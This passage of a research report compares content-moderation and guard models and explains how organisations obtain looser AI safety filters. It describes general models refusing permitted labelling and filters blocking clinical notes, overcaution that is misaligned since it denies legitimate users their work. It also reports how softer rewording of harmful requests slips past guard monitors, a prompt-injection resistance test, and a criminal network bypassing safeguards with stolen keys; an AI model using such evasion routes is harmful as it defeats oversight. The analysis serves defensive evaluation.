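The designs overlap. CoPE-B-A4B, from the moderation company Zentropi, reads a policy but answers only "1" or "0". According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, customers can turn the Nemotron model's written reasoning on or off. Reasoning takes longer, but it lets a reviewer see how the model applied the policy. A score such as 0.08 doesn't explain the decision, so a network that must explain its decisions to users would need another model or a person to write the explanation.

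### Why a fixed set of answers removes refusals but not mistakes

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and choosing one. Suppose a general model starts its reply to the charity's post with "I" (as in "I'm sorry") 60% of the time, "Yes" 30% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Left to write freely, it will usually refuse. But software can look only at the two permitted answers:

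score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

The network now gets a score instead of a refusal, but the score is wrong because the charity did not break the policy. Whatever made the model likely to refuse may also have made "Yes" more likely than "No". This error is harder to notice than a refusal because a mistaken 0.75 looks like any other score.

A developer can train the model further so that it gives almost all the probability to the permitted answers, but its choice among them still depends on the labels it learned from. The Qwen Team had several general Qwen models vote on labels for the unlabelled part of Qwen3Guard's training data. On examples that people had also labelled, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 for severity. This is good agreement, but if all the voting models tend to treat a quoted slur as an attack, Qwen3Guard can learn the same mistake.

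Moderation models that read a policy and write out their reasoning could still refuse to label content. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model produced no unsafe output on a standard test of requests for hateful content, so it has kept the kind of safety training that teaches models to decline. The report does not count refusals on labeling tasks. Customers can require a fixed output format, which should prevent most refusals in prose, and can run the model on their own computers without a provider's filter.

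### Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

Early language models built for moderation learned from fairly small datasets. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 13,997 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 and 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma in 2024. Qwen3Guard, from 2025, used more than 1.19 million.

Llama Guard 4, the latest version covered in *TRACE*, has 12 billion parameters. Meta trained it in 2025 on in-house data. It can check text and images, and it returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the category of any violation. *TRACE* lists it as unable to use custom categories, but *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adaptable through its prompt. It scored 0.045 out of 1 on Zentropi's test (described below) of how well models follow different policies, so it seems to adapt very little in practice.

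A newer moderation model can perform worse than an older one. In the Qwen Team's tests on English prompts, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. WildGuard, which is older and smaller than Llama Guard 4, scored 85.8.

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. To keep the model from reacting to superficial features, its developers paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". They also needed examples of harmful replies. Safety-trained models rarely write these, which makes it harder to build the moderation models meant to replace them, so the developers used models that had not yet had safety training.

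The "controversial" label lets a customer choose between a strict mode, which treats doubtful content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The developers report an average F1 score of 90.0 for the largest model on English prompts, the best in their comparison, but they calculated it using whichever mode did better on each of seven tests. A customer normally has to pick one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86, roughly level with WildGuard and slightly below PolyGuard, another guard model, at 87.0.

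### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, named for their roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It made them by training its open-weight gpt-oss models further to reason from a policy that the user supplies. In OpenAI's own test, each model received several policies at once and had to label every text correctly under all of them:

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
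|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

One wrong label is enough to fail a text, so a score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, it would correspond to about 93% per policy, though OpenAI does not give the number of policies. The clearest result is the gain of 11 to 14 points over the ordinary gpt-oss models, which suggests that training on the task helps a good deal even when the underlying model stays the same.

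The advantage over GPT-5 was less consistent. The smaller safeguard model did better on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (an F1 score of 82.9 against 79.8) but slightly worse on ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot (79.9 against 81.0).

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and it needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for risks with too few labelled examples, and for cases where explainable labels matter more than speed. But the technical report warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material or fail to reflect the policy. A network should therefore check the reasoning before sending it to a user whose post it has deleted.

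The models are also worse than their predecessors at ignoring some instructions from users. In one test, a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its general instructions. The smaller safeguard model resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. This was a chat test, and OpenAI advises against using the models for chat, but people also write posts with notes to the moderating model, so a network should test the model on such posts.

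OpenAI's language test has a similar gap. The models answered general-knowledge questions in 14 languages about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss models, but OpenAI did not test whether they could apply a policy in those languages.

### PolicyLM and CoPE

PolicyLM-1.7B is an open-weight decision model with 1.7 billion parameters from the company Musubi. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) announced it on October 6 in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* on ROOST's website. The model reads a policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories in one pass. Сизов reports that it takes less than 50 milliseconds per message and needs no retraining when the policy changes, but describes its output as a yes-or-no judgement. Both descriptions of the output can be correct if the network uses a threshold to convert the score into a yes or no.

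Musubi says PolicyLM is fast enough for live chat, but its announcement includes no accuracy figures or explanation of how the company trained the model. Until independent results appear, a network would have to test PolicyLM on its own messages to judge the model's accuracy.

Zentropi has published more about its CoPE models. The first had 9 billion parameters and was based on Google's Gemma 2. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on what they call contradictory examples, which pair the same post with different policies and opposite labels. The charity's post, for instance, would get a "1" under a policy that bans dehumanising language even in quotations, and a "0" under the policy above. A model that had only learned that "vermin" is bad would get one of the two wrong, so the model has to use the policy to get both right.

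The newest member of the family, CoPE-B-S1, appeared in October 2026. It is a true decision model and can answer up to 26 policy questions about a post at once. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that in many models, the answer to one bundled question affects the others, so a strong "yes" on hate speech might raise the score for threats. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, but still suggests asking questions with doubtful answers again on their own before a serious step such as closing an account.

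Scores from different models can't be used interchangeably. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the published description of the 2026 text model, warns that this model is more confident on average than its predecessor. A social network that kept its old threshold after an update could start deleting more or fewer posts, even though its policy and users had not changed.

### Against a general model under the same policy

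Zentropi has run one of the few tests in which moderation models and general ones judged the same forum posts under the same written policies. It covered seven subjects, including hate speech, violence and drugs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 | Hate speech F1 | Violence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
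| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer violations than CoPE, but all four general models in the table had lower precision. On toxic speech, GPT-5.4 found every violating post, but 59% of the posts it flagged were not violations. Its recall suggests that refusals caused few misses, but this depends on how Zentropi scored refusals, which it does not explain. If it counted them as violations, as Selvanayagam and Kurti did with memes, they would have raised recall.

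CoPE-B-A4B started as Gemma 4 26B, so the difference between their rows, 0.05 on average, is the best available estimate of what Zentropi's training added. On hate speech the difference is only 0.01, so a network that mostly needs to find hate speech might do nearly as well with the free general model, provided it does not refuse.

These results need some caution because Zentropi sells moderation and wrote the policies. The policies in the test were new to CoPE, but the training and test examples came from the same internal collection, which probably favoured CoPE. Some of the test sets also seem very small. The recall figures for violence are consistent with a test set containing only 39 violating posts, of which CoPE would have found 31 and GPT-5.4 would have found 35. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

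*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) also found that general models did fairly well, in this case on posts from the social network Bluesky. When all the human labellers agreed about a post, the models found 95% to 98% of the rude ones. They hardly ever mistook a harmless post for intolerance or a threat, but they missed considerably more of the posts that really were intolerant or threatening. Posts that everyone agrees on are the easy ones, so results on ordinary posts are likely to be worse.

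Moderation models have a much clearer advantage in cost. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists prices alongside its test of "steerability", which measures how well a model follows different policies on the same content:

| Model | Steerability | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.01, after a free allowance |
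| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 |
| Jev | 0.622 | $0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 |

Checking DoorDash's 4 million chat messages a day would cost about $10,000 a day with GPT-5.4 and $40 with CoPE-B-S1, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per message, including the policy. The GPT-5.4 figure excludes any text the model writes, which may be thousands of tokens per decision if it reasons. At the lower price, a company could afford to check everything with a model that reads its policy.

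Speed matters as much in live chat, where DoorDash's language model was too slow to check every message. The original CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, but Chakrabarti and colleagues themselves put the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds. PolicyLM reportedly takes 50 milliseconds, which would meet that limit. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes lets the check finish after the user has seen the content.

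None of this helps much with memes, which GPT-5 so often refused to classify. The gpt-oss-safeguard models and CoPE-B-A4B cannot take images. A network would need Llama Guard 4 or the version of CoPE that accepts images. That version of CoPE had the best average F1 score in Zentropi's test, at 0.82.

### From chatbot conversations to users' posts

Developers made Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard mainly to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it replies. Qwen3Guard's rules for user messages cover attempts to get unsafe answers and queries on potentially harmful subjects. A post such as "Refugees are vermin" makes no request but is harmful because other people will read it, and a model trained on requests may have had few such examples in its training data. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that guard models like these may not suit users' posts.

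Zentropi's results support the warning. Llama Guard 4 found only 36% of the posts that broke the sexual content policy, and ShieldGemma found about 5% of those that broke the violence policy. The two models did better on hate speech, finding 87% and 98% of the violating posts, probably because most definitions of hate speech overlap. But only 56% of the posts that either model flagged for hate speech broke the policy.

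The test required the guards both to judge posts instead of conversations and to follow somebody else's policy. To find out which change caused more of the trouble, researchers could label forum posts by Llama Guard's own categories and see whether it does better. The low steerability score suggests that the unfamiliar policy was a large part of the problem. Policy-reading models should therefore transfer better, because a network can describe in the policy what it wants to find in a post.

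Some products can be used both to guard chatbots and to moderate forums. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes an earlier version of Musubi's model whose default mode scores chatbot prompts for a fixed list of hazards. Its custom mode uses categories and rules the customer writes. A forum that left the default on would be using a chatbot guard without realising it.

### What guards miss

A guard in front of a chatbot is useful only if it stops requests that the chatbot would otherwise answer. Karne measured this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026). Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. Gemma 4 31B, a safety-trained model, answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

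The model refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 86% of these, two automated graders both found at least one answer harmful, so the softer versions were not simply more innocent requests.

Karne then set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests and compared what it caught:

| Guard | Share flagged of indirect requests that Gemma refused | Share flagged of indirect requests that Gemma answered | Missed, out of the 344 |
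|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% | 153 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 99%. An ordinary benchmark full of blunt requests would therefore make both look excellent, although Gemma already refuses nearly all of them. A company that relies on a guard should measure the guard's recall on the harmful requests its own chatbot answers.

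Adding more guards helped little. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard alone flag the same share of harmless requests, it missed 116. The guards mostly miss the same requests, so running a second one costs more but adds very little protection.

To find out why, Karne calculated how Qwen3Guard's activations change when a request becomes blunter, then added that change to indirect requests without altering their text. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A change calculated only from harmless requests, such as blunter and softer versions of an everyday question, raised the share to 96%. This is fairly strong evidence that bluntness itself affects the guard's verdict, though Karne tested only one guard. It is also the best evidence that a model that never refuses can have the same bias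 as models that do.

Retraining worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. But it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. After Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data, that fell to 1.1%, and recall was still 89%. However, the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe prompts that contain alarming words, up from 0.4% before retraining.

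Training a guard on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones is meant to reduce such false alarms, but it can also make the guard miss harmful requests. When Karne added 1,350 of these prompts from OR-Bench to training on the original harmful requests, recall fell from 42% to under 4%. Many of the OR-Bench prompts are indirect, so the guard apparently learned that indirect requests are safe. Zentropi's contradictory examples avoid a similar problem by showing the same text under both labels.

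Karne tested only single English requests to a chatbot, so the percentages do not apply directly to users' posts. Karne also had to leave out the most sensitive subjects because the rewriting model refused them. But hostile posts vary in bluntness too. "Some guests have outstayed their welcome in this town" could express the same wish as the caption about refugees, and a guard that reacts to bluntness would probably miss it. Specialised models in the Persian hate speech benchmark did very badly on implicit hate.

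The study is more encouraging for a network that uses a moderation model only as a backup. The posts that a general model refuses to label tend to be more toxic, and Karne's four guards flagged 76% to 99% of blunt requests. A guard could therefore catch many violations that would otherwise go unlabelled. It would probably also flag the charity's post, which contains the same blunt sentence as the original, so the network should still have a person check flagged posts before deleting them.

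## Who can get looser safeguards, and on what terms?

A moderation model can label a threat, but it can't translate one or summarise 40,000 messages for a detective. Those tasks need a general model. If its safeguards block too many requests, the organisation using it can try to get them loosened. The change it should ask for depends on which safeguard is blocking the requests.

### Four instruments

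Suppose a charity wants a model to summarise meetings between its staff and victims of assault. The simplest step is to explain who the charity is and what the summaries are for in a system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before every request. The charity can also change a filter setting or ask the provider for a contractual exception to its rules. Or it can use a separately trained or served model, such as an open-weight model on its own computers or a version that a provider offers only to approved customers.

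| Instrument | Effect on the provider's filter | Effect on the model's own refusals | Effect on account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Little or none | Can reduce them, but sometimes increases them | None |
| Filter setting | Direct, within the provider's limits | None | None |
| Contractual exception | None, unless the provider also changes the setting | None | Can make the use permissible, and may end human review |
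| Separate model | No provider's filter if the charity runs the model itself | Direct, if the developer trained the model for the task | No monitoring if the charity runs the model itself |

A charity with a signed exception may still get the reply "I can't help with that", because a contract does not retrain the model.

### What a stated purpose changes

The Model Spec's permission to transform user-supplied text depends on the task and hardly at all on who is asking. The 2025 version applies it to otherwise forbidden output, both restricted content (such as weapons instructions and private data) and sensitive content (such as gore, hate speech and extremist propaganda).

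OpenAI's rule covers only text that the user includes, not content that the model would have to fetch from a link or a title, so it doesn't apply to a moderation tool that sends only a post's web address. The model also must not improve dangerous material. If a bomb-making manual gives a wrong quantity, the model may translate the mistake but should not correct it. In one of OpenAI's examples, which is useful for investigators, a model should turn an uploaded alumni directory into a table of names and phone numbers but refuse to look up a private number itself.

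The ban on hateful content and the permission to transform it both have "Root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so a business's system prompt cannot override either. A moderator needs no special status to have the model label a post.

The Spec also bans sexual content involving minors, but a model may discuss such content in non-graphic educational contexts, including references to rape or abuse in someone's account of personal harm. So a model could summarise the mother's letter about the sports coach if it kept a factual tone and left out graphic detail.

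OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, so the transformation rule probably survives in some form. A team that relies on the rule's exact wording should still read the current text.

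Anthropic gives the business's purpose more weight. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' published rules, describes how the company trains Claude against a "constitution" of principles. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions from an "operator", a business that builds on Claude, much like those from a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the reason is unstated. Operators get less benefit of the doubt for instructions that could do more harm.

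If an operator explains in the system prompt that Claude sorts reported posts for a social network's safety team, Claude should label the caption about refugees, because the reason for reading it is obvious and a label does almost no harm. The same explanation would not as easily justify writing fifty new captions to test the network's filters, because those captions could do harm if the operator were lying. No stated purpose can override the constitution's absolute prohibitions, which include generating CSAM.

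Telling a model the purpose of a task can also fail to change how it labels content. Anthropic's guide to content moderation warns that Claude's safety training may lead it to flag particularly dangerous content whatever the prompt says. The guide's example is an adult website that permits explicit posts, which Claude flags anyway. Because Claude returns a label and does not refuse, the site's software would detect no error, and the site would be enforcing Anthropic's standard instead of its own.

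Stating a purpose can also backfire, as it did in the tests on computer security and Swiss criminal judgments. A team should therefore compare its own system prompt with a plain one on a few hundred real items.

### Microsoft's two approvals

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn Azure's filter partly or fully off. Microsoft approves only managed customers, who work with one of its account teams, and customers in an eligible programme. A separate form covers abuse monitoring, and Microsoft may apply stricter criteria to those requests for some advanced models.

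Approval adds two filter settings. "No filters" stops the filter from blocking anything. Microsoft says "Annotate only" also stops the blocking but still returns severity scores. A moderation team would usually want "Annotate only" because the team can use the scores to order its review queue.

The new setting may not apply to every part of a product. According to Microsoft, a guardrail (its current name for a set of filters and other controls) on an agent completely overrides the one on the underlying model. If a team switches off the model's violence filter but the agent has a stricter guardrail, the agent will still block violent evidence.

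Abuse monitoring, unlike the filter, looks for patterns over time. Microsoft scores an account partly on how often harmful content appears in its prompts and answers, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. A moderation team's ordinary work could score highly on frequency and severity. Another AI model then usually reviews a sample, and Microsoft employees step in when the automated result is too uncertain. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can normally explain or fix the problem before losing access, except in severe or repeated cases.

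For customers with modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft does not store prompts for human review or let its employees read them. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can still limit the account if it detects signs of severe or recurring abuse. It may then ask the customer to turn human review back on.

The exemption from human review mainly protects confidentiality. It suits a law firm that cannot let outsiders read a client's documents, and it is the one Relativity obtained. It offers much less protection against a mistaken suspension, and could make one more likely, because it removes the reviewers who might have recognised the traffic as legal evidence. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

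### The contract behind the filter

Microsoft's Code of Conduct applies regardless of filter settings. It prohibits content that "describes, features, or promotes" child sexual exploitation, and has similar rules for graphic violence and self-injury. Read literally, "describes" would cover a victim's statement to the police. The Code's opening rule is narrower. It covers processing or classifying content in ways that can inflict harm, and a lawyer's use of a victim's statement does not do that.

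A written exception also lets customers collect, classify and generate otherwise prohibited content to evaluate, train and improve safety systems for their own use. They may use any resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting, and they must still comply with the law, including any duty to report or destroy the material.

A social network building a hate speech classifier fits this exception well, but a historian coding massacre testimony or a defence lawyer searching a client's phone records does not, because neither is improving a safety system. They have to argue instead that their work causes no harm. Microsoft seems to accept that argument in practice, because it lists legal review and investigations as reasons to switch off harmful-content protection in Copilot Chat. But the lawyer's position would be more secure if the Code also named legal work.

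Microsoft's approval for modified filtering or monitoring can change what a customer's contract allows as well as how its content is filtered. The Code forbids customers to identify people from their faces or voices, "except to the extent" that they have this approval. A separate rule forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police departments in the United States, so the Code is stricter with American police on this point than with other customers.

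Microsoft's staff disagree about whether approved customers can turn off every filter. According to the documentation, these customers get "full content filtering control". But the moderator who answered van Halen in November 2025 said that some protections, including those against explicit violence, apply to everyone, and that there is no approval path for research, journalism or forensic analysis. Two months later, B.B (2026) asked about a tool much like the charity's in *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content*. B.B's tool summarised meetings in victim support and rehabilitation, and the filter blocked transcripts that mentioned past abuse or self-harm, even at what B.B called the lowest setting. A different moderator replied that approved customers could disable the filters.

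Both moderators could be right if Azure has another layer of filtering that customers cannot configure, as a forum member suggested to Mujtaba. If so, an approved customer could switch off everything on the settings page and still have evidence of child abuse blocked. Anyone who needs to process such evidence should get a written answer from Microsoft before building a product on Azure.

### The other providers compared

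Developers can loosen Gemini's adjustable filters without applying to Google. Two developers of legal tools complained on Google's forum about the fixed protections, but no one pointed them to an exception process.

Anthropic's published exceptions to its usage policy are for selected government customers. The company may adapt its restrictions to fit a customer's public mission and legal authority, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. These customers are still subject to the bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Ordinary moderation should not need an exception, because the policy targets people who create or spread hateful content. A researcher whose account was suspended by mistake would have to appeal, since the exception process is not open to researchers.

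OpenAI's rules also have two levels. The Spec covers what the model should write, while the *Usage Policies* cover what people do with the product. The company monitors use and may cut off customers who break or circumvent its rules. OpenAI's tools for police and its CSAM classifier, both described earlier, are separate programmes with their own conditions.

| Provider | Who can get looser rules | What changes | What stays fixed | Who decides |
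|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Any customer for thresholds; managed customers and eligible programmes for the rest | Filter; storage and human review of prompts | Code of Conduct; automated monitoring; possibly some filters | The customer for thresholds, Microsoft for the rest |
| Google | Any developer | Filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content | Protections against child exploitation and other severe harms | The developer |
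| OpenAI | Any user who supplies the text | What the model may reproduce | Ban on sexual content involving minors; system-level blocks | The model, for each request |
| Anthropic | Any business through its system prompt; selected governments by contract | What Claude assumes about a request; some use restrictions | Absolute prohibitions, including CSAM | Claude for each request, Anthropic for contracts |

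For a team that labels hate speech, Google's arrangement is the easiest to use because it requires no approval. Microsoft's requires approval but then offers more, because the filter's scores remain available. OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions concern the model's behaviour, so they don't help when a separate filter has already rejected the prompt.

### The psychiatric notes

An exception request may achieve little, as a case from November 2025 shows. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described a medical transcription service that already worked well for doctors and was expanding to psychologists and psychiatrists. Their notes must record self-harm risk, but Azure kept blocking phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions".

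Müller's company had customised the filters, reduced the other categories as far as it could, and asked for an official exception for self-harm. Support staff replied that they had forwarded the request. The blocks continued, and Müller warned that the company would have to switch providers.

Under Microsoft's definitions, the filter probably should not have blocked these phrases, because text that mentions self-harm in a medical context counts as safe. But the medium level includes "personal experiences about self-harm/suicide", which could also describe a note that a patient reports past suicidal ideation. A classifier that gives too little weight to the clinical setting would choose the medium level and treat a sentence recording that a patient is not suicidal as a warning sign.

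The replies offered few quick solutions. A Microsoft moderator called the self-harm filter intentionally conservative and wrote that Microsoft does not support removing it completely on general-purpose services but allows narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical ones. Applicants can expect to have to show verified clinician logins, patient consent, audit records, secure storage and a signed Business Associate Agreement. The agreement is a contract under American health privacy law, though Müller's service ran in Switzerland.

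The moderator suggested that, in the meantime, clinicians approve or redact each note before it goes to the model. This would take up much of the time the product was meant to save. The moderator also suggested starting each note with a tag saying it was written by an authenticated psychiatrist, but conceded that this was "not a guaranteed bypass". If it did work reliably, anyone could type the same tag to get around the safeguards.

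A volunteer moderator pointed out that Azure does not filter its speech-to-text models. The service could therefore transcribe a session unfiltered, and would face the filter only when it sent the transcript to a language model for a structured note. This is probably the most useful advice in the thread, because the service would still have a complete record if the language model step failed.

Nothing in the thread shows that Microsoft approved the exception, so the case does not prove that approved exceptions fail. The source of the blocks is also uncertain. Müller blamed the safety filter but also asked for a model that would not trigger "a refusal". If the model itself was declining some notes, a filter exemption would not have fixed those failures. Before applying for an exemption, a developer should check the filter's severity scores to find out whether the filter is responsible.

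### Who gets approved

No provider appears to publish how many applications it receives or approves. Microsoft says it will reply within 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer, on a page that still lists registration deadlines from 2023. It rejects forms sent from personal email addresses and limits an approved customer to the use selected on the form. Customers without an account team may apply and wait to hear about an eligibility programme, but Microsoft also says it cannot currently accept requests to become a managed customer.

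Several applicants have described what happened to them on Microsoft's forums:

| Applicant | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Munoz (2024), in *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* | Chatbots on sexual and reproductive health for a nonprofit | Found that only managed customers could apply, and that nobody could become one |
| nonplasmic (2025), in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* | Removing filters that were "too strict" | Rejected |
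| Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers* | Faster replies for a company in Microsoft's own startup programme | Rejected as "Unmanaged" |
| Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API* | A Scottish startup that has to process sensitive data | Rejected as "Unmanaged" |

Bell's case is the most relevant to evidence and support work. The startup had already set the filter to block only high-severity text, but the filter still blocked its prompt after it redacted everything that might be misread. Bell asked how to remove the filter and three days later reported the rejection, calling it "a serious blocker" for a product that had taken a year to build. Hussein had believed the company was a managed customer because it had a customer manager, but the manager did not reply.

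These cases are better evidence of why Microsoft refuses applications than of how often, because people whose applications succeed have little reason to post on a support forum. Hussein and Bell wanted different things, one speed and the other access to sensitive text, but Microsoft gave both the same one-word reason, which concerned their commercial relationship and not their purpose. A large retailer with an account team can at least have its reasons considered, but a rape crisis centre without one may not.

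That rule probably divides academics and lawyers too. A researcher at a large university may be able to apply through the university's Microsoft account, but an independent historian with a personal email address cannot. A national law firm is likely to have an account team, unlike a defence lawyer who works alone. Government bodies have a further advantage, because Microsoft provides a separate application form for Azure Government, its cloud for the US public sector. A prosecutor's office could use that form, and perhaps a state-run public defender could too, but a private lawyer defending the same case normally could not.

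OpenAI has a programme for police units that work on child safety, and Anthropic has contractual exceptions for governments, but neither appears to have an equivalent for defence lawyers. They may therefore have to search the same violent chat logs with a more restricted model than the police used.

Small organisations also have more trouble getting help when a provider blocks their service. In *Azure AI Foundry HTTP 403 "unusual behavior" block on Elevate-grant resource*, an Australian educational charity using a Microsoft grant reported that Azure had blocked its service for more than 24 hours. Its basic support plan did not allow it to open a ticket through either of the usual channels, so it posted on a community forum in the hope that an engineer would see it. The block was unrelated to a filter exception, but a small hotline or research group could have the same difficulty reaching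 support if Microsoft suspended its account over abusive content.

Some users can avoid the approval process. A small firm can buy software from a vendor that already has an exemption, as Relativity's customers do for human review, though the firm depends on the terms the vendor negotiated. A lawyer with Copilot Chat can use its harmful-content switch if an administrator allows it. The charity with the meeting transcripts could move to Gemini, where the adjustable filters are already off. It could also run an open-weight model on its own machines without anyone's permission, provided it has someone who can maintain the model.

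## What risks do looser deployments create?

If Microsoft switched off Azure's filter for the charity that summarises meetings with assault victims, the summaries would start to work, but anyone who obtained the charity's access would also have an unfiltered model. Looser safeguards create several such risks, and the evidence for them is uneven. Criminals have stolen and resold access to AI services, and people have hidden instructions in material that an AI system was going to review. Other risks, such as offenders practising on a CSAM classifier, are supported mainly by argument.

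### Stolen, shared and repurposed access

Software usually identifies itself to a model's provider with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key gets the customer's permissions, which may include an exemption from filtering.

Thieves have already used Microsoft customers' keys to generate illicit content. Microsoft discovered this in late July 2024 and then found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the network responsible, which the company calls Storm-2139. Some members built tools to get around the safeguards, others resold access with instructions, and their customers made sexual images, often of celebrities. In another article, Microsoft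 describes court documents alleging that the network created thousands of abusive images.

Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website that the network relied on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists legal claims ranging from computer fraud to racketeering. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

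None of these accounts describes a stolen key that came with an exemption. The network had to bypass the safeguards itself, and a key from a customer whose filter was off would have saved it some of that work. A police officer could also lend a login to a colleague, or a social media company's marketing staff could borrow the unfiltered model. The accounts include no public cases of this kind of sharing either, so this part of the risk is inferred.

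A separate key for each task limits the damage. The social network could give its moderation software a key that works only from the company's own servers and has a daily quota, and keep its other products on a filtered account. This takes engineers' time, and the quota may run out when hateful posts surge, such as after a terrorist attack. The provider can also restrict an approved key to the approved purpose, but then a detective with an urgent new question has to wait for permission.

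### Models that read abuse can also write it

A general model that can translate a threat can also write one, because only the prompt differs. A provider that removes safeguards so the model will read abhorrent content usually removes the safeguards against writing it too.

For *The Safety Divide*, the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, sent ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. It found harmful content in 68% of the answers about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% of the answers to a request for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, and 14% of the answers to a request to write Holocaust denial.

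These percentages are rough because the researchers identified harmful content largely by searching for words such as "weapon" and "racist". People also reviewed replies, but the count may still include some answers that condemned the request. Many of the addresses were wrong. The models were ordinary releases with their safety training intact, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of loosening it. A small OpenAI model got a nearly perfect score because it refused almost every prompt, which ADL itself treats as a flaw in the score.

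Sokhansanj (2025) profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to a summary in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The 2026 study tracked 3,471 original uncensored models on public sites, along with 8,164 redistributed versions.

These numbers also weaken the case against loosening safeguards for moderators. Someone who wants a thousand hateful captions can download a free model instead of stealing a social network's API key. Looser safeguards add more danger where free models are less capable than the provider's, or where even one successful request does serious harm.

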